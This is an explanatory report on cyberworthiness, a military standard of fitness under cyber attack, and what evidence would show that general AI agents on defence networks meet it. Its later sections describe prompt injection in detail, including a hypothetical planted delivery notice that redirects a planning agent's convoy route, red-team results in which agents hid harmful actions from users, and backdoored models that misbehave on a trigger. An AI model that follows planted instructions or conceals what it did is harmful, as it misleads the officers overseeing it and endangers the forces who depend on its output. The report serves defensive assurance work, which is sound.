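# Cyberworthiness: the security proof required before general AI is used in military operations

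## What cyberworthiness means and how general AI entered military use

Cyberworthiness is the assessed fitness of a military capability to carry out its mission while an adversary attacks it through cyberspace. The assessment covers people and processes as well as technology, and is valid only for a stated context of use. Australian Defence based the idea on airworthiness and developed it in the late 2010s for ships, aircraft, weapons and networks. In December 2025, the United States began opening large AI models to its whole defence workforce, and in May 2026 it signed agreements to bring them onto classified networks. This military use raises the question of what evidence would show that such a model is fit for operations under attack.

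### The airworthiness model

An accountable authority clears a military aircraft to fly when it judges that the design analyses, test results and maintenance records are sufficient evidence of safety for a stated use. This evidence applies to one configuration and one set of roles. A transport cleared to carry cargo needs separate clearance to drop parachutists, and an aircraft with a new engine or a rewritten flight-control program needs a new assessment. The authority can also ground the aircraft later if inspections lapse or a fault is found elsewhere in the fleet.

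Australian Defence has regulated its own aircraft along these lines since the 1990s, and it later wrote similar regimes for ships (seaworthiness) and land equipment (landworthiness). Fowler and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber Evaluation and Management Toolkit (CEMT)*, trace cyberworthiness to these regimes. They built a software tool at the University of New South Wales to help the Australian Defence Force (ADF) assess cyber risk. They treat the word "worthiness" as a deliberate commitment to engineering analysis that is rigorous enough to support the claim and that the decision-maker can follow. They cite the navy's seaworthiness manual, under which officials must make decisions mindfully, collaboratively, accountably and transparently.

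They think the usual way of approving a computer system falls short of that standard. An assessor audits the system against a list of security controls, estimates the remaining risk from the gaps, and passes the result to an official, who accepts or refuses the risk. The assessor does much of the weighing of these gaps mentally, so an official without cyber expertise has to take the assessor's word and can hardly be answerable for a risk that nobody has explained.

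### How Australian Defence carried the idea over

Before the term "cyberworthiness" was in use, Joiner (2016) argued in *Integrating Cyber-Survivability into ADF Platform Development* that Australia was accepting major weapons platforms into service without first testing them against cyber attacks. Joiner was the Australian Defence Force's Director-General of Test and Evaluation from 2010 to 2014. Australian policy did not require operational tests, which show how equipment performs in realistic use, to include representative cyber threats. The American forces had had clear policies on this since 2009. In 2014, American testers carried out sixteen major cyber-security evaluations and found "significant vulnerabilities on nearly every acquisition program". Joiner estimated that Australia was about six years behind the United States.

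The American process that Joiner wanted Australia to adopt has six steps, and three kinds of team dominate at different points. White teams first check that the system complies with the required security controls. Blue teams then search for known vulnerabilities with the full cooperation of the system's operators. Finally, red teams attack the system covertly, as a hostile state or malicious insider would, while the defenders try to detect the intrusion and recover. A system can pass the compliance check and still fail badly against the red team.

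Joiner's example was the Hobart-class air warfare destroyer, a Spanish ship design carrying American combat systems, built to Australian requirements from 2004. Its trials were likely to include supersonic missiles and electronic warfare but no cyber attack, because the project was late and over budget and cyber trials would have needed extra money. Australia also could not simply rely on American test results for the American equipment, since a different operating environment may expose different points of entry. Joiner recommended testing each new system together with the older systems it connects to, as a compromise between testing only the new equipment and retesting everything, which would be prohibitively expensive.

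Joiner used the term "cyber-survivability". According to iTnews' *Defence begins 'cyber-worthiness' ratings*, the term "cyber-worthiness" appeared in a mid-2017 research paper proposing that independent experts assess designs for Defence. Vice Admiral Ray Griggs then told a Senate estimates hearing on 29 May 2018 that the ADF's new joint information warfare unit was working on the idea, so that forces sent to an operational theatre would be cyberworthy as well as seaworthy or airworthy. The iTnews story, published the next morning, dates his testimony to "last night", and the Senate Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Legislation Committee's *Budget Estimates 2018-19* (2018) lists Defence as appearing on 29 May.

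The headline on the iTnews story somewhat overstated the testimony. Griggs described a growing body of work in a unit that then had 40 or 50 people, and gave no example of a finished rating. But the intended scope was already wide. Griggs warned that anything with an external communications channel could be at risk, even pumps connected to a control and monitoring system.

Three years later the work was still at an early stage. Major General Coyle, then Head of Information Warfare, gave the fullest public account of it in a July 2021 talk to the Royal United Service Institute of New South Wales. Defence had begun a pilot and a limited implementation, with one focus area each in the navy, army and air force. The full task was much larger because Defence was protecting more than 1,000 networks and over 320,000 endpoints and devices.

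### Security, resilience and worthiness

Coyle distinguished cyberworthiness from cyber security by what each is meant to protect. Cyber security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and their data, so that outsiders cannot read the data, nobody can alter it without permission, and authorised users can reach it when needed. Cyberworthiness is meant to protect the mission. A naval commander wants the ship to sail where the government sends it and do what its designers intended there, and the condition of its networks matters to the extent that it affects this.

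A system's security and its cyberworthiness can differ in either direction. A logistics network could keep all its data confidential but stop working when one server fails, which would endanger a unit that depends on it for ammunition. Conversely, van Zomeren and colleagues (2025) note in *Regulating Cyberworthiness*, a study of how regulators handle hazardous machinery under computer control, that a breach of confidentiality need not affect such a system's worthiness, because the secrecy of its data may not be critical to its operation. For the same reason, they reject inferring the worthiness of a whole installation from the security of its computers. Worthiness also depends on the age of the equipment, how operators apply updates and the system's dependence on other systems.

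Resilience is closer to worthiness, and writers often treat the two as the same. Coyle asked what cyber resilience is and answered "cyber worthiness"; van Zomeren and colleagues observe that Western countries use the terms somewhat interchangeably. The distinction is still useful. Resilience is the ability to keep working through a successful attack and recover from it, while worthiness is a judgement, based on evidence, that a capability has enough security and resilience for a particular job.

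That judgement depends on the mission, which determines which failures matter. Coyle called cyberworthiness "necessarily context dependent" and tied the assessment to the capability manager's operating intent. The capability manager is a senior officer, typically of three-star rank, who is accountable for a capability from development to disposal under the Australian Department of Defence's *The One Defence Capability System (ODCS) Manual* (2025). The manual defines capability as the power to achieve a desired effect in a nominated environment, within a specified time, and to sustain it. By that definition, a radio network that takes six hours to recover from an attack might serve a supply depot well but be useless to an air-defence battery.

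Coyle extended the assessment to people and processes by using the "fundamental inputs to capability", Defence's checklist of everything a working capability needs, industry support included. An encrypted link offers little protection if its operators share passwords, and a backup system may be of little use to a crew that has never practised switching to it. Defence also relies on commercial infrastructure that it does not control. Coyle called this "grey terrain" and wanted mission planners to account for it.

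Cyberworthiness has no settled definition. The Defence document that Fowler and colleagues quote calls it the "desired outcome" of policy and assurance activities, Coyle described it as a framework for managing risk, and van Zomeren and colleagues define it as a state of the system. The difference matters in practice because an official can sign a finding about a system but not a framework. The relevant definition for a decision about use is the one Fowler and colleagues draw from the older worthiness regimes, which is a claim about a particular system, supported by evidence that the decision-maker can understand.

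Little public information is available on how the Australian scheme works today. The 2025 capability manual defines dozens of terms but not cyberworthiness. An undated contractor's advertisement, *Cyber Security Manager (NV1 Defence)*, mentions a Defence Cyberworthiness Coordination Office and a Cyberworthiness Plan that the successful applicant would keep up to date. This suggests a working bureaucracy, but the advertisement does not describe its standards. In May 2026 the Australian Department of Defence (2026) described COHERE, a new concept for how the force operates across cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. COHERE is guidance for shaping the future force, not a test that a system can pass or fail. Practice may also lag behind policy, since the Australian National Audit Office has found lapsed or missing accreditation among Defence's ordinary computer systems.

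### Where the analogy with airworthiness weakens

Griggs told the senators that cyberworthiness was "not the same as sea- and air-worthiness but a similar notion". The largest difference is that the danger comes from attackers, who can read a published remedy and try something else. Metal fatigue, icing and bird strikes occur at rates that engineers can estimate from tests and fleet records, and publishing a remedy does not change those rates. Joiner quoted two American specialists, Rice and Russell, who likened the modern cyber threat to an insurgency because its methods keep changing and attackers may enter with legitimate credentials, which makes them look like ordinary users.

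Some of the reasoning that makes aircraft safe does not hold against an adversary. Engineers fit two independent hydraulic systems because two rare and unrelated failures will almost never coincide, but an adversary can cause both at once. Three Australian naval officers, Boswell, Mooney-Collett and Keane, give the example of an unlocked door, which may not matter until there is an unlocked vault behind it. Their shipboard example is a set of washing machines with automated alarms, wired into the ship's monitoring network. Poor software in the machines could then impair a system that the crew needs in a fight, although neither the machines nor the network looked dangerous when assessed alone.

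A clean service history is also weaker evidence of cyberworthiness than of airworthiness. Ten thousand uneventful flying hours are evidence that an airframe is sound, but a military system can run for years without incident while an adversary holds a working attack against it. Joiner pointed out that an adversary can probe an older system, work out how to disable it, and store the method for later use, perhaps without leaving a trace.

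Boswell and colleagues conclude that engineers should assume any system can be compromised and build it to recover and to keep working in a degraded state. They would still place cyberworthiness inside the navy's seaworthiness rules, with "objective quality evidence" from regular operational tests on ships configured as they deploy. That seems right for the form of the decision, because an accountable authority, a stated use, evidence open to inspection and the power to withdraw approval all carry over from aviation. The content of the evidence is closer to that from testing combat aircraft against missiles and jamming, where the threat also comes from people who learn.

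The two kinds of assurance already overlap in Australian military aviation, but only on safety. The Defence Aviation Safety Authority, which regulates military airworthiness, recommends protecting aircraft systems from intentional unauthorised electronic interactions that could endanger the aircraft. An aircraft that landed safely after an attack wiped its mission data would satisfy that aim, but passing Coyle's test would also depend on whether it had completed its task.

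### General AI, agents and single-purpose systems

The original accounts of cyberworthiness dealt with conventional platforms and networks. General AI differs from these in ways that affect how the phrase "stated use" applies. "General AI" here means large models that people can use for many tasks, and agents built on such models; it does not imply human-level intelligence. A large language model consists of billions of learned numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to produce output text from input text, one fragment at a time. The output is often persuasive but sometimes wrong. Developers do not program each task separately. The same weights can summarise a report, translate an intercepted message or write software, depending on the input.

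An agent is a model joined to tools, memory and a control loop. The loop begins when software passes the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a file search, a database query or an email account. The model's output may name a tool and give the details of a request. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the output marks the task as finished or the software reaches a limit. What the agent can do therefore depends on its tools and permissions at least as much as on the model.

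A single-purpose target recogniser, by contrast, sorts images from a drone into tanks, trucks and neither. It takes one kind of input and has only a few possible outputs, so testers can gather labelled images from the expected terrain and weather, count the misses and false alarms, and report an error rate for that job. An enemy can still deceive it with camouflage or a doctored image, and it needs security testing as much as any other military software. But the testers know what a wrong answer looks like and what depends on it, and the recogniser cannot take other actions, such as sending an email.

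Nobody can list all of a general model's tasks in advance, and many of them have no single correct answer to score the output against. An agent also acts on its output, so one that reads supply reports and files requisitions could misread a report and order the wrong parts. If some of the reports come from contractors, people outside the armed forces can write text that the model will process. If an administrator later gives the agent access to the movement schedule, the system can fail in a new way and attackers have a new reason to target it, even though the model's weights haven't changed. A cyberworthiness finding would therefore have to specify the tools, permissions and data sources along with the model, much as an airworthiness clearance specifies the aircraft's configuration.

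### The scale of military use

The largest known military deployment of general AI is GenAI.mil, a web portal of the US Department of War (the Department of Defense's name since late 2025). The department unveiled it in December 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government as the first product and more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors as the intended users. Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* that, five months later, over 1.3 million of them had used the portal, sending tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents. The agent count does not distinguish agents that can act on other systems from chat assistants with stored instructions.

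On 31 August 2026 the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, described ChatGPT as intended for unclassified, document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, with custom assistants for repetitive tasks such as travel forms. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini have all cleared Impact Level 5. American defence officials use Impact Levels to grade cloud environments by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, and Level 5 is the highest grade for sensitive data that is not classified.

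The department had also planned to offer Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic wanted the contract to limit mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. The department then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered its products removed from national security systems. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled the designation "illegal and baseless". Vincent describes the dispute as one over terms of use, so neither the designation nor the ruling is much evidence of how well the model withstands attack.

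The department took a larger step, into classified work, in May 2026, when it announced agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret, and officials use Level 7 for more highly classified environments. According to Edwards, the stated purposes are to improve situational understanding, synthesise data faster and support decisions in complex operations. The department is also pursuing a programme called Agent Network to develop agents for battle management and decision support.

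A model that fills in travel forms and a model that helps a headquarters understand a battle may share most of their weights. They would still need separate cyberworthiness findings on Coyle's account, because an hour's outage or a subtly false summary does much more harm at the headquarters.

No cyberworthiness finding for a general AI system appears to have been published, in Australia or elsewhere. The Australian literature covers platforms, networks and machinery, and the American announcements give Impact Levels and signed agreements. Unpublished findings may exist, since governments usually classify what they learn about the weaknesses of their own systems, as Joiner noted. An equivalent might also go by another name, most likely "cyber resilience". The department's published material on GenAI.mil supports a narrower claim, that the environment meets the department's rules for holding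 sensitive unclassified data. It does not establish whether a planning staff could finish its work after an attacker had corrupted the documents the model reads or cut the connection to the data centre.

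## The security claims a general AI system would have to meet

An official deciding whether a general AI system is fit for operations needs a security claim specific enough to test, such as that this version of the system, in this role, will withstand this kind of attacker for the next six months. Testers can then look for an attack that disproves it. The broader claim that "the system is secure" is false of every computer system in service if it means that no attacker will ever succeed in any use, and if it means something looser, it is too vague for any test result to count against it.

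### The assurance case

Engineers defend a claim of this kind with an assurance case, which is a structured set of claims, evidence for them, and an argument that the evidence supports them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for American military AI. Every system has the same top-level claim, that it will achieve what its owners intend, without unacceptable risk, throughout its life, as long as it operates within a defined scope. Developers break this into sub-claims, decide in advance what evidence each one needs and who will review it, and then test and improve the system until the reviewers accept the case.

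The argument is the easiest part to leave out. Suppose testers feed a system 300 hostile documents and none of them changes its output. This result supports a claim about enemy documents only if the 300 resemble what the enemy would write, the tested version is the one in service, and the testers would have noticed a subtle change. A reviewer can dispute any of these assumptions once they are written down.

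Writing down the security claims also exposes gaps between specialists. Kapusta and colleagues describe how two groups can each do their job properly and still miss a weakness. A penetration-testing team, which tries to break into software, checks an application for familiar weaknesses but doesn't test whether doctored input could push the model into a serious error. Meanwhile, a safety board approves a robot's mechanical parts without learning that a malicious sensor feed could make the robot move dangerously.

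The framework leaves each organisation to decide what level of risk or performance is acceptable. The "defined scope" also has to be set carefully. If it covers only reports from authorised units, a forged report falls outside it, and the top-level claim stays true even if the forgery ruins the plan. Kapusta and colleagues do treat adversaries as a cause of risk, and they want developers to document foreseeable misuse. The scope therefore has to include what an attacker knows, what they can reach and how many times they can try.

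### A planning agent on a classified network

Suppose a logistics headquarters installs a planning agent on a classified network. The agent reads incoming reports, including fuel and ammunition returns from units, delivery notices from contractors and messages from allied forces. It queries databases of stock, vehicles and routes, then drafts orders, such as one to move forty pallets of artillery ammunition to a forward depot by Thursday. An officer approves, changes or rejects each draft, and the agent cannot issue an order itself.

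The example is hypothetical, but it resembles the decision support that the Department of War wants from models on its classified networks. A testable claim about the agent might read: "Version 12 drafts supply orders for this headquarters, with read access to three named databases and no other tools. An enemy who can insert text into contractors' reports, but has no account on the network, will cause it to draft a harmful order in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. This finding is valid for six months, or until someone changes a component."

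Changing any part of this claim changes the evidence needed to support it. An enemy with a stolen password is a different attacker, who could alter the stock database directly instead of writing a hostile report. If the headquarters lets the agent send orders without approval, one harmful draft in a thousand may be far too many, because each would be sent as an order.

### Four claims about the system

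An attacker can reach the planning agent by sending it text to read, by tampering with its components before installation or during an update, or by breaking into the computers that run it. The system must meet a security claim for each route, and a fourth claim because one of these attacks may succeed anyway. Boswell and colleagues wanted engineers to assume that any naval system can be compromised for the same reason.

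The *resistance claim* is that hostile content does not redirect the agent. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user. For example, a contractor's delivery notice might include a sentence instructing any automated reader to treat a certain bridge as closed. The claim covers the agent's actions and drafts, not only the model's raw output, so it still holds if the model follows the injected sentence but the surrounding software blocks the resulting request.

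The *integrity claim* is that the model, data and software are what their suppliers and administrators say they are. An attacker might poison the training data or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger. A backdoored model could estimate fuel needs correctly in every exercise but underestimate them whenever a report contains the name of a real operation. Checking that the installed file matches the supplier's file might not reveal this, because the supplier's file could contain the backdoor too.

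The *platform claim* is that the servers, accounts and network resist attack and keep their secrets, including the model's weights and the plans passing through it. An intruder who only reads draft supply orders still does serious harm, because the orders show where a force intends to go.

The *continuity claim* is that the mission continues after a successful attack. The staff would have to notice that something was wrong, isolate the agent, and either restore a sound version or plan by hand. If the headquarters issues supply orders every twelve hours, it could probably tolerate a six-hour recovery but not a two-day one. The evidence also has to cover how quickly the planners can work by hand, since they may be slow at it after a year with the agent.

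Strength in one claim does not always make up for weakness in another. Good recovery can limit the damage from a corrupted order, but restoring the servers cannot make a plan secret again once the enemy has read it. The resistance claim also depends on the integrity claim, because tests on one model are little use if the network is running a different one.

### Two claims about the evidence

Evidence for these four claims can be weak or out of date, so the assurance case needs two more claims about the evidence itself.

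The *confidence claim* is that the testers' evidence meets a stated level of confidence. If 300 independent attempts to redirect the agent all fail, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that attempts of that kind succeed less than about 1 percent of the time. To support the figure of one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. The calculation covers only attempts like theirs, and an enemy in the field may try something else.

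The *currency claim* is that the evidence still applies. Results for version 12 apply to version 13 only once someone shows that the differences don't matter. A new database connection or a newly published attack can also make old results obsolete. Kapusta and colleagues treat assurance after fielding as valid only while the system stays within its scope. They require reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear.

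### What American law requires

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of Congress's annual defence act, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a department-wide AI security policy that addresses seven threats. Prompt injection and jailbreaks (wording that gets a model past its own rules) fall under the resistance claim. Model tampering, supply-chain attacks and serialization attacks (malicious code hidden in a model file that runs when a computer loads the file) fall under the integrity claim. Data leakage and model extraction (copying a model or its behaviour) fall mostly under the platform claim.

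None of the seven threats concerns continuity of operations. Congress did require standards to ensure "integrity and resilience" against corruption and unauthorised manipulation, but that is closer to resisting an attack than to continuing to operate during one. A policy could address all seven threats and still leave the headquarters without supply orders for two days after an intrusion.

The policy was due on 16 June 2026 and a report on the department's existing AI security practices on 31 August. No public copy of either had appeared by early December 2026. The department may still have met both deadlines, since the report goes to the armed services committees and the law does not require publication. But nobody outside government can currently check the planning agent against the policy.

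*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a public Department of War instruction in force since 8 September, makes "verifiable assurance" a condition for operating software on the department's networks. The services, commands and agencies must hold machine-readable evidence of each product's components, build integrity and application security. This evidence supports the integrity claim, but it suits conventional code better than model weights, because an inventory can show which model is installed but not what behaviour its training produced.

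The same instruction requires these organisations to determine the risk of each use of AI, set measurable benchmarks, verify them before deployment and monitor them during operation. These duties correspond fairly closely to the confidence and currency claims. However, they appear in the instruction's part on AI in software development, so it is unclear how far they would bind a planning agent that writes no software.

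*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) separately requires the department to write a security framework that covers insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft, and to impose it on contractors that develop, store or host its AI. Security must be proportional to the harm that would follow if someone stole or tampered with the technology, and the most capable systems take priority. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the legal category that includes computers handling classified information or the command of forces. Congress also instructed the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

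Congress intended the framework to extend existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which certifies the cyber security of defence contractors. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, the department suspended the second phase of that scheme on 13 July 2026 and began a review to reduce the burden on companies. Part of the basis for the AI rules is therefore unsettled.

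*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) grades systems differently, with levels of assessment that depend on "ultimate use case-based risk". It established a team to write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. The framework must include testing procedures, security requirements and periods for validating models, and these periods are relevant to the currency claim. The team must finish the framework by June 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the team. In November, Soldier Systems reported in *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) that the office had been renamed.

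The protection of weights should be graded by the model's capability, as in section 1513, because stolen weights are equally valuable to an enemy whether the headquarters used the model for memos or battle plans. The harm from a redirected agent depends on its task, so resistance and continuity should be graded by use, as in section 1533. A department that graded only by capability might guard a powerful model's weights closely and then connect the model to the ammunition database with little further testing.

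Congress also limited compulsory assessment under section 1533 to "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year in the department and meet other conditions. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, object that some of the most powerful systems, in highly consequential uses, may have very few users. For example, if the planning agent served a headquarters with sixty planners, it would fall outside the compulsory assessment however much ammunition it moved, unless officials counted users elsewhere. Basumallik and colleagues also note that Congress left "ultimate use case-based risk" undefined. This gives the team room to adapt as models change, but makes it hard for Congress to judge the team's progress.

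WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* notes that the Biden administration's framework for national security AI listed prohibited and high-risk uses, and that Congress did not order a similar list for the Pentagon. President Trump rescinded the memorandum behind that framework, along with its guidance, in June 2026. The White House's replacement, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not rank uses by danger.

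The new memorandum adds the supplier to the list of possible attackers. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. For the planning agent, this would rule out a silent model update, even a well-intentioned one. Such an update would also undermine the currency claim. The president gave officials 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit baseline security practices and standard test methods for review before publication.

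The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) quotes nine qualities that intelligence agencies' testing standards must evaluate when the agencies use publicly available models in classified settings. The list includes safety, fairness and trustworthiness, but not security or resilience. Testers could evaluate all nine qualities without attacking the model, unless they interpreted "safety" or "trustworthiness" to require it.

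### European and British requirements

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is more useful on measurement. A working group defined several dozen properties of trustworthy military AI and proposed ways to measure many of them. For data integrity, it suggests comparing a model's digital fingerprint with the original before each use, watching for odd behaviour and logging every change. For robustness, it suggests simulating attacks and measuring the resulting errors and delays. But it defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", and a claim to meet that definition is as hard to support as the claim that "the system is secure".

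The working group measures resilience by the average time to recovery and calculates availability as

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recovery. An agent that runs for 700 hours between failures and takes 20 hours to recover has an availability of about 97 percent. So does one that runs for 70 hours and recovers in 2. For a headquarters that issues orders every twelve hours, the first agent misses at least one cycle at every failure, while the second may miss none. Averages also assume that failures arrive without regard to the mission, whereas an enemy would try to cause one on the morning of an offensive. The continuity claim therefore needs a maximum recovery time under attack, alongside the average.

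The working group offers no metric for certification or for "AI self-protection", its term for an AI system's ability to prevent disclosure, reverse engineering and misuse. These two properties are the closest to a cyberworthiness finding. Many of the measures it does offer come from ordinary software engineering, where practice is more mature.

British policy puts more weight on process and responsibility. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) applies to all defence projects that include AI and separates what teams "must" do from what they "should" do. According to *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, JSP 936 requires teams to build security in from the start and to address adversarial threats and risks specific to AI. Suppliers must provide assurance for their products, including where the data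 came from. These duties cover much of the resistance and integrity claims, but they are instructions to engineers rather than results a system must achieve.

The ministry declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. That fits an assurance case, in which two planning agents with the same purpose can deserve different findings. But the ministry described its directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply, which seems to leave room for systems with known gaps. In June 2026, *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) was still examining the practical challenges of applying the directive.

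### How the standard rises with consequence

The American, European and British documents together cover most of the six claims, but none specifies how much evidence is enough for a given task. The table below illustrates one way to set that requirement for three uses of the same model.

| Claim | Drafting a memo | Planning supply | Proposing targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Known injection attacks fail | Skilled testers writing new attacks rarely alter an order | Testers with a hostile state's resources and months to prepare fail to alter a proposal |
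| Integrity | The model matches the supplier's file | Administrators can also trace the reference data | Specialists also search for backdoors, and staff check proposals against separate sources |
| Platform | Meets the rules for the data it holds | Meets classified-network rules and limits who can see plans | Also withstands a malicious insider |
| Continuity | A day's outage is tolerable | Orders resume within one planning cycle | Staff can stop the tool at once and work without it |
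| Confidence | A modest sample of attacks | Thousands of attempts, with a stated error rate | Independent testing, plus hard limits on what the agent can do |
| Currency | Yearly review | Retest after any change to model, tools or data | Retest after any change and before each new operation |

An error in a memo usually leads to an embarrassing correction. A bad supply order can leave a unit short of ammunition, though the staff may have hours or days to catch it. A strike on the wrong building is irreversible, and an officer choosing among proposed targets under time pressure may have little chance to find the mistake. A program that suggests targets for a human to choose from can therefore have very serious consequences, even though it is only at level two of the European working group's five levels of autonomy for weapons.

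The standard also has to be higher because the enemy can repeat an attack. If one hostile report in a thousand succeeds, and each attempt is independent, an enemy who sends a thousand has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a hundred thousand would take about 300,000 test attempts without a single success, and those attempts would have to be as inventive as the enemy's. More testing of the same kind is therefore unlikely to be enough for target proposals. The designers would also have to restrict the agent, for example by having separate software reject any proposal that a second sensor has not confirmed.

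Some claims become stricter faster than others, depending on how the system is used. A targeting staff may prefer no proposal to a corrupted one, and can tolerate an outage if it can still work by hand. A supply headquarters may find a long outage worse than an occasional poor draft. Even a memo assistant needs strong platform security if it can search the files of a million people, because that access makes a breach serious.

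A system's use can also change after its assessment. Suppose the planning agent has passed at the middle standard, and an intelligence officer notices that it is good at estimating which depots a force cannot do without. The officer pastes in reports about the enemy's depots and uses the agent's ranking of them to choose which to strike. The model, permissions and network haven't changed, but the agent is now proposing targets, and the evidence used to assess it was gathered for moving supplies.

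## Resistance to hostile content and limits on what an agent can do

The resistance claim is that no hostile content the planning agent reads will redirect it. By late 2026 the best commercial models ignored most planted instructions, but determined testers could still redirect them. A headquarters can make a stronger claim about what a redirected agent can do.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

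When an officer gives the planning agent a task, the surrounding software combines the developer's standing rules, the officer's request and the incoming reports into one long sequence of text for the language model, with markers to show where each part begins. Developers train the model to give the rules and the request priority over anything in a report. However, the model computes all its output from the whole sequence, and nothing in the calculation blocks a report's words from affecting what it does next. A complete block would make the agent useless, since news that a depot has run out of diesel ought to change the plan. The model learned to prioritize the officer's request from examples, and this tendency is strong for wording that resembles them but less predictable for other wording.

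Ordinary software can have a similar flaw, but programmers can fix it reliably. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form, such as a search box, and a carelessly written program runs them. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. An engineer can find the faulty line, correct it and rerun the attack, which will keep failing as long as the correction stays in place.

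A model has no equivalent line of code to correct. Retraining it on an attack that worked makes similar attacks less likely to succeed, but its developer cannot show that a reworded version will fail. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### One planted report

Suppose an enemy breaks into a haulage contractor's email and plants an instruction in a delivery notice. As in the earlier example, the instruction is to treat a certain bridge as closed. The notice reaches the headquarters overnight among dozens of others. In the morning, an officer asks the agent to draft the order to move ammunition to the forward depot by Thursday.

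The model first requests the stock records, as the officer would expect, and then requests routes to the depot. The route database lists the bridge as open, but the model follows the planted sentence and drafts an order that sends the convoy along a southern road that takes a day longer. Every query was within the agent's permissions, so the access logs look normal. The officer sees a well-written order with a plausible route and signs it. A gun battery runs short of shells on Thursday night, and the staff may blame a slow convoy.

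The attacker could also corrupt the facts the agent works from without changing its task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes between these two kinds of attack. For example, the notice might falsely report that a flood had closed the bridge. This contains no instruction, so a model that ignored every instruction in reports would still plan around the flood. Military staffs have always received false reports, and their usual remedy of checking a second source works here too.

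An agent with more tools can do more damage. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), a published account of the tests on that model, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. The planning agent could not forward anything, because the headquarters gave it no tool for sending messages.

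### How often attacks succeed

In March and April 2025 the AI security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack agents built on 22 leading models, in 44 simulated workplaces. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make the agents break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that more than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and that every model could be made to perform every kind of target behaviour. Attacks planted in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks that a user typed directly. When the aim was a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8 percent and 4.2 percent. More capable models were not consistently more resistant.

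In most of the 41 scenarios in a second Gray Swan competition, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, attackers had to write a fake marketing email that made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The same trick against the planning agent might hide a battery's urgent request for shells. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

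These lower rates do not by themselves show that models had improved since 2025, because concealment made success harder and the organisers counted attempts instead of sessions. Participants kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate until the end, which suggests that they had not run out of ideas. But they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks that get only one exchange with the agent.

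Later results are clearer evidence of progress. Gray Swan collected 1,804 successful attacks into a benchmark of 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports that an attacker had a 0.1 percent chance of redirecting Claude Fable 5.1 on the first attempt and a 1.0 percent chance within 15. The best rival model's rate was 9.2 percent within 15 attempts, and most rivals were between 24 and 53 percent. Google had caught up by December 2026, when Gray Swan launched a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* puts Gemini 4 Argon at 2.3 percent within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind.

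The same tracker put Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, at 94.3 percent. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was at 64.7 percent, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Nvidia is one of the eight companies with agreements to put AI on the Department of War's classified networks. This model may not be in use there, but its result shows that an official cannot assume a recent model from an approved supplier will resist planted instructions.

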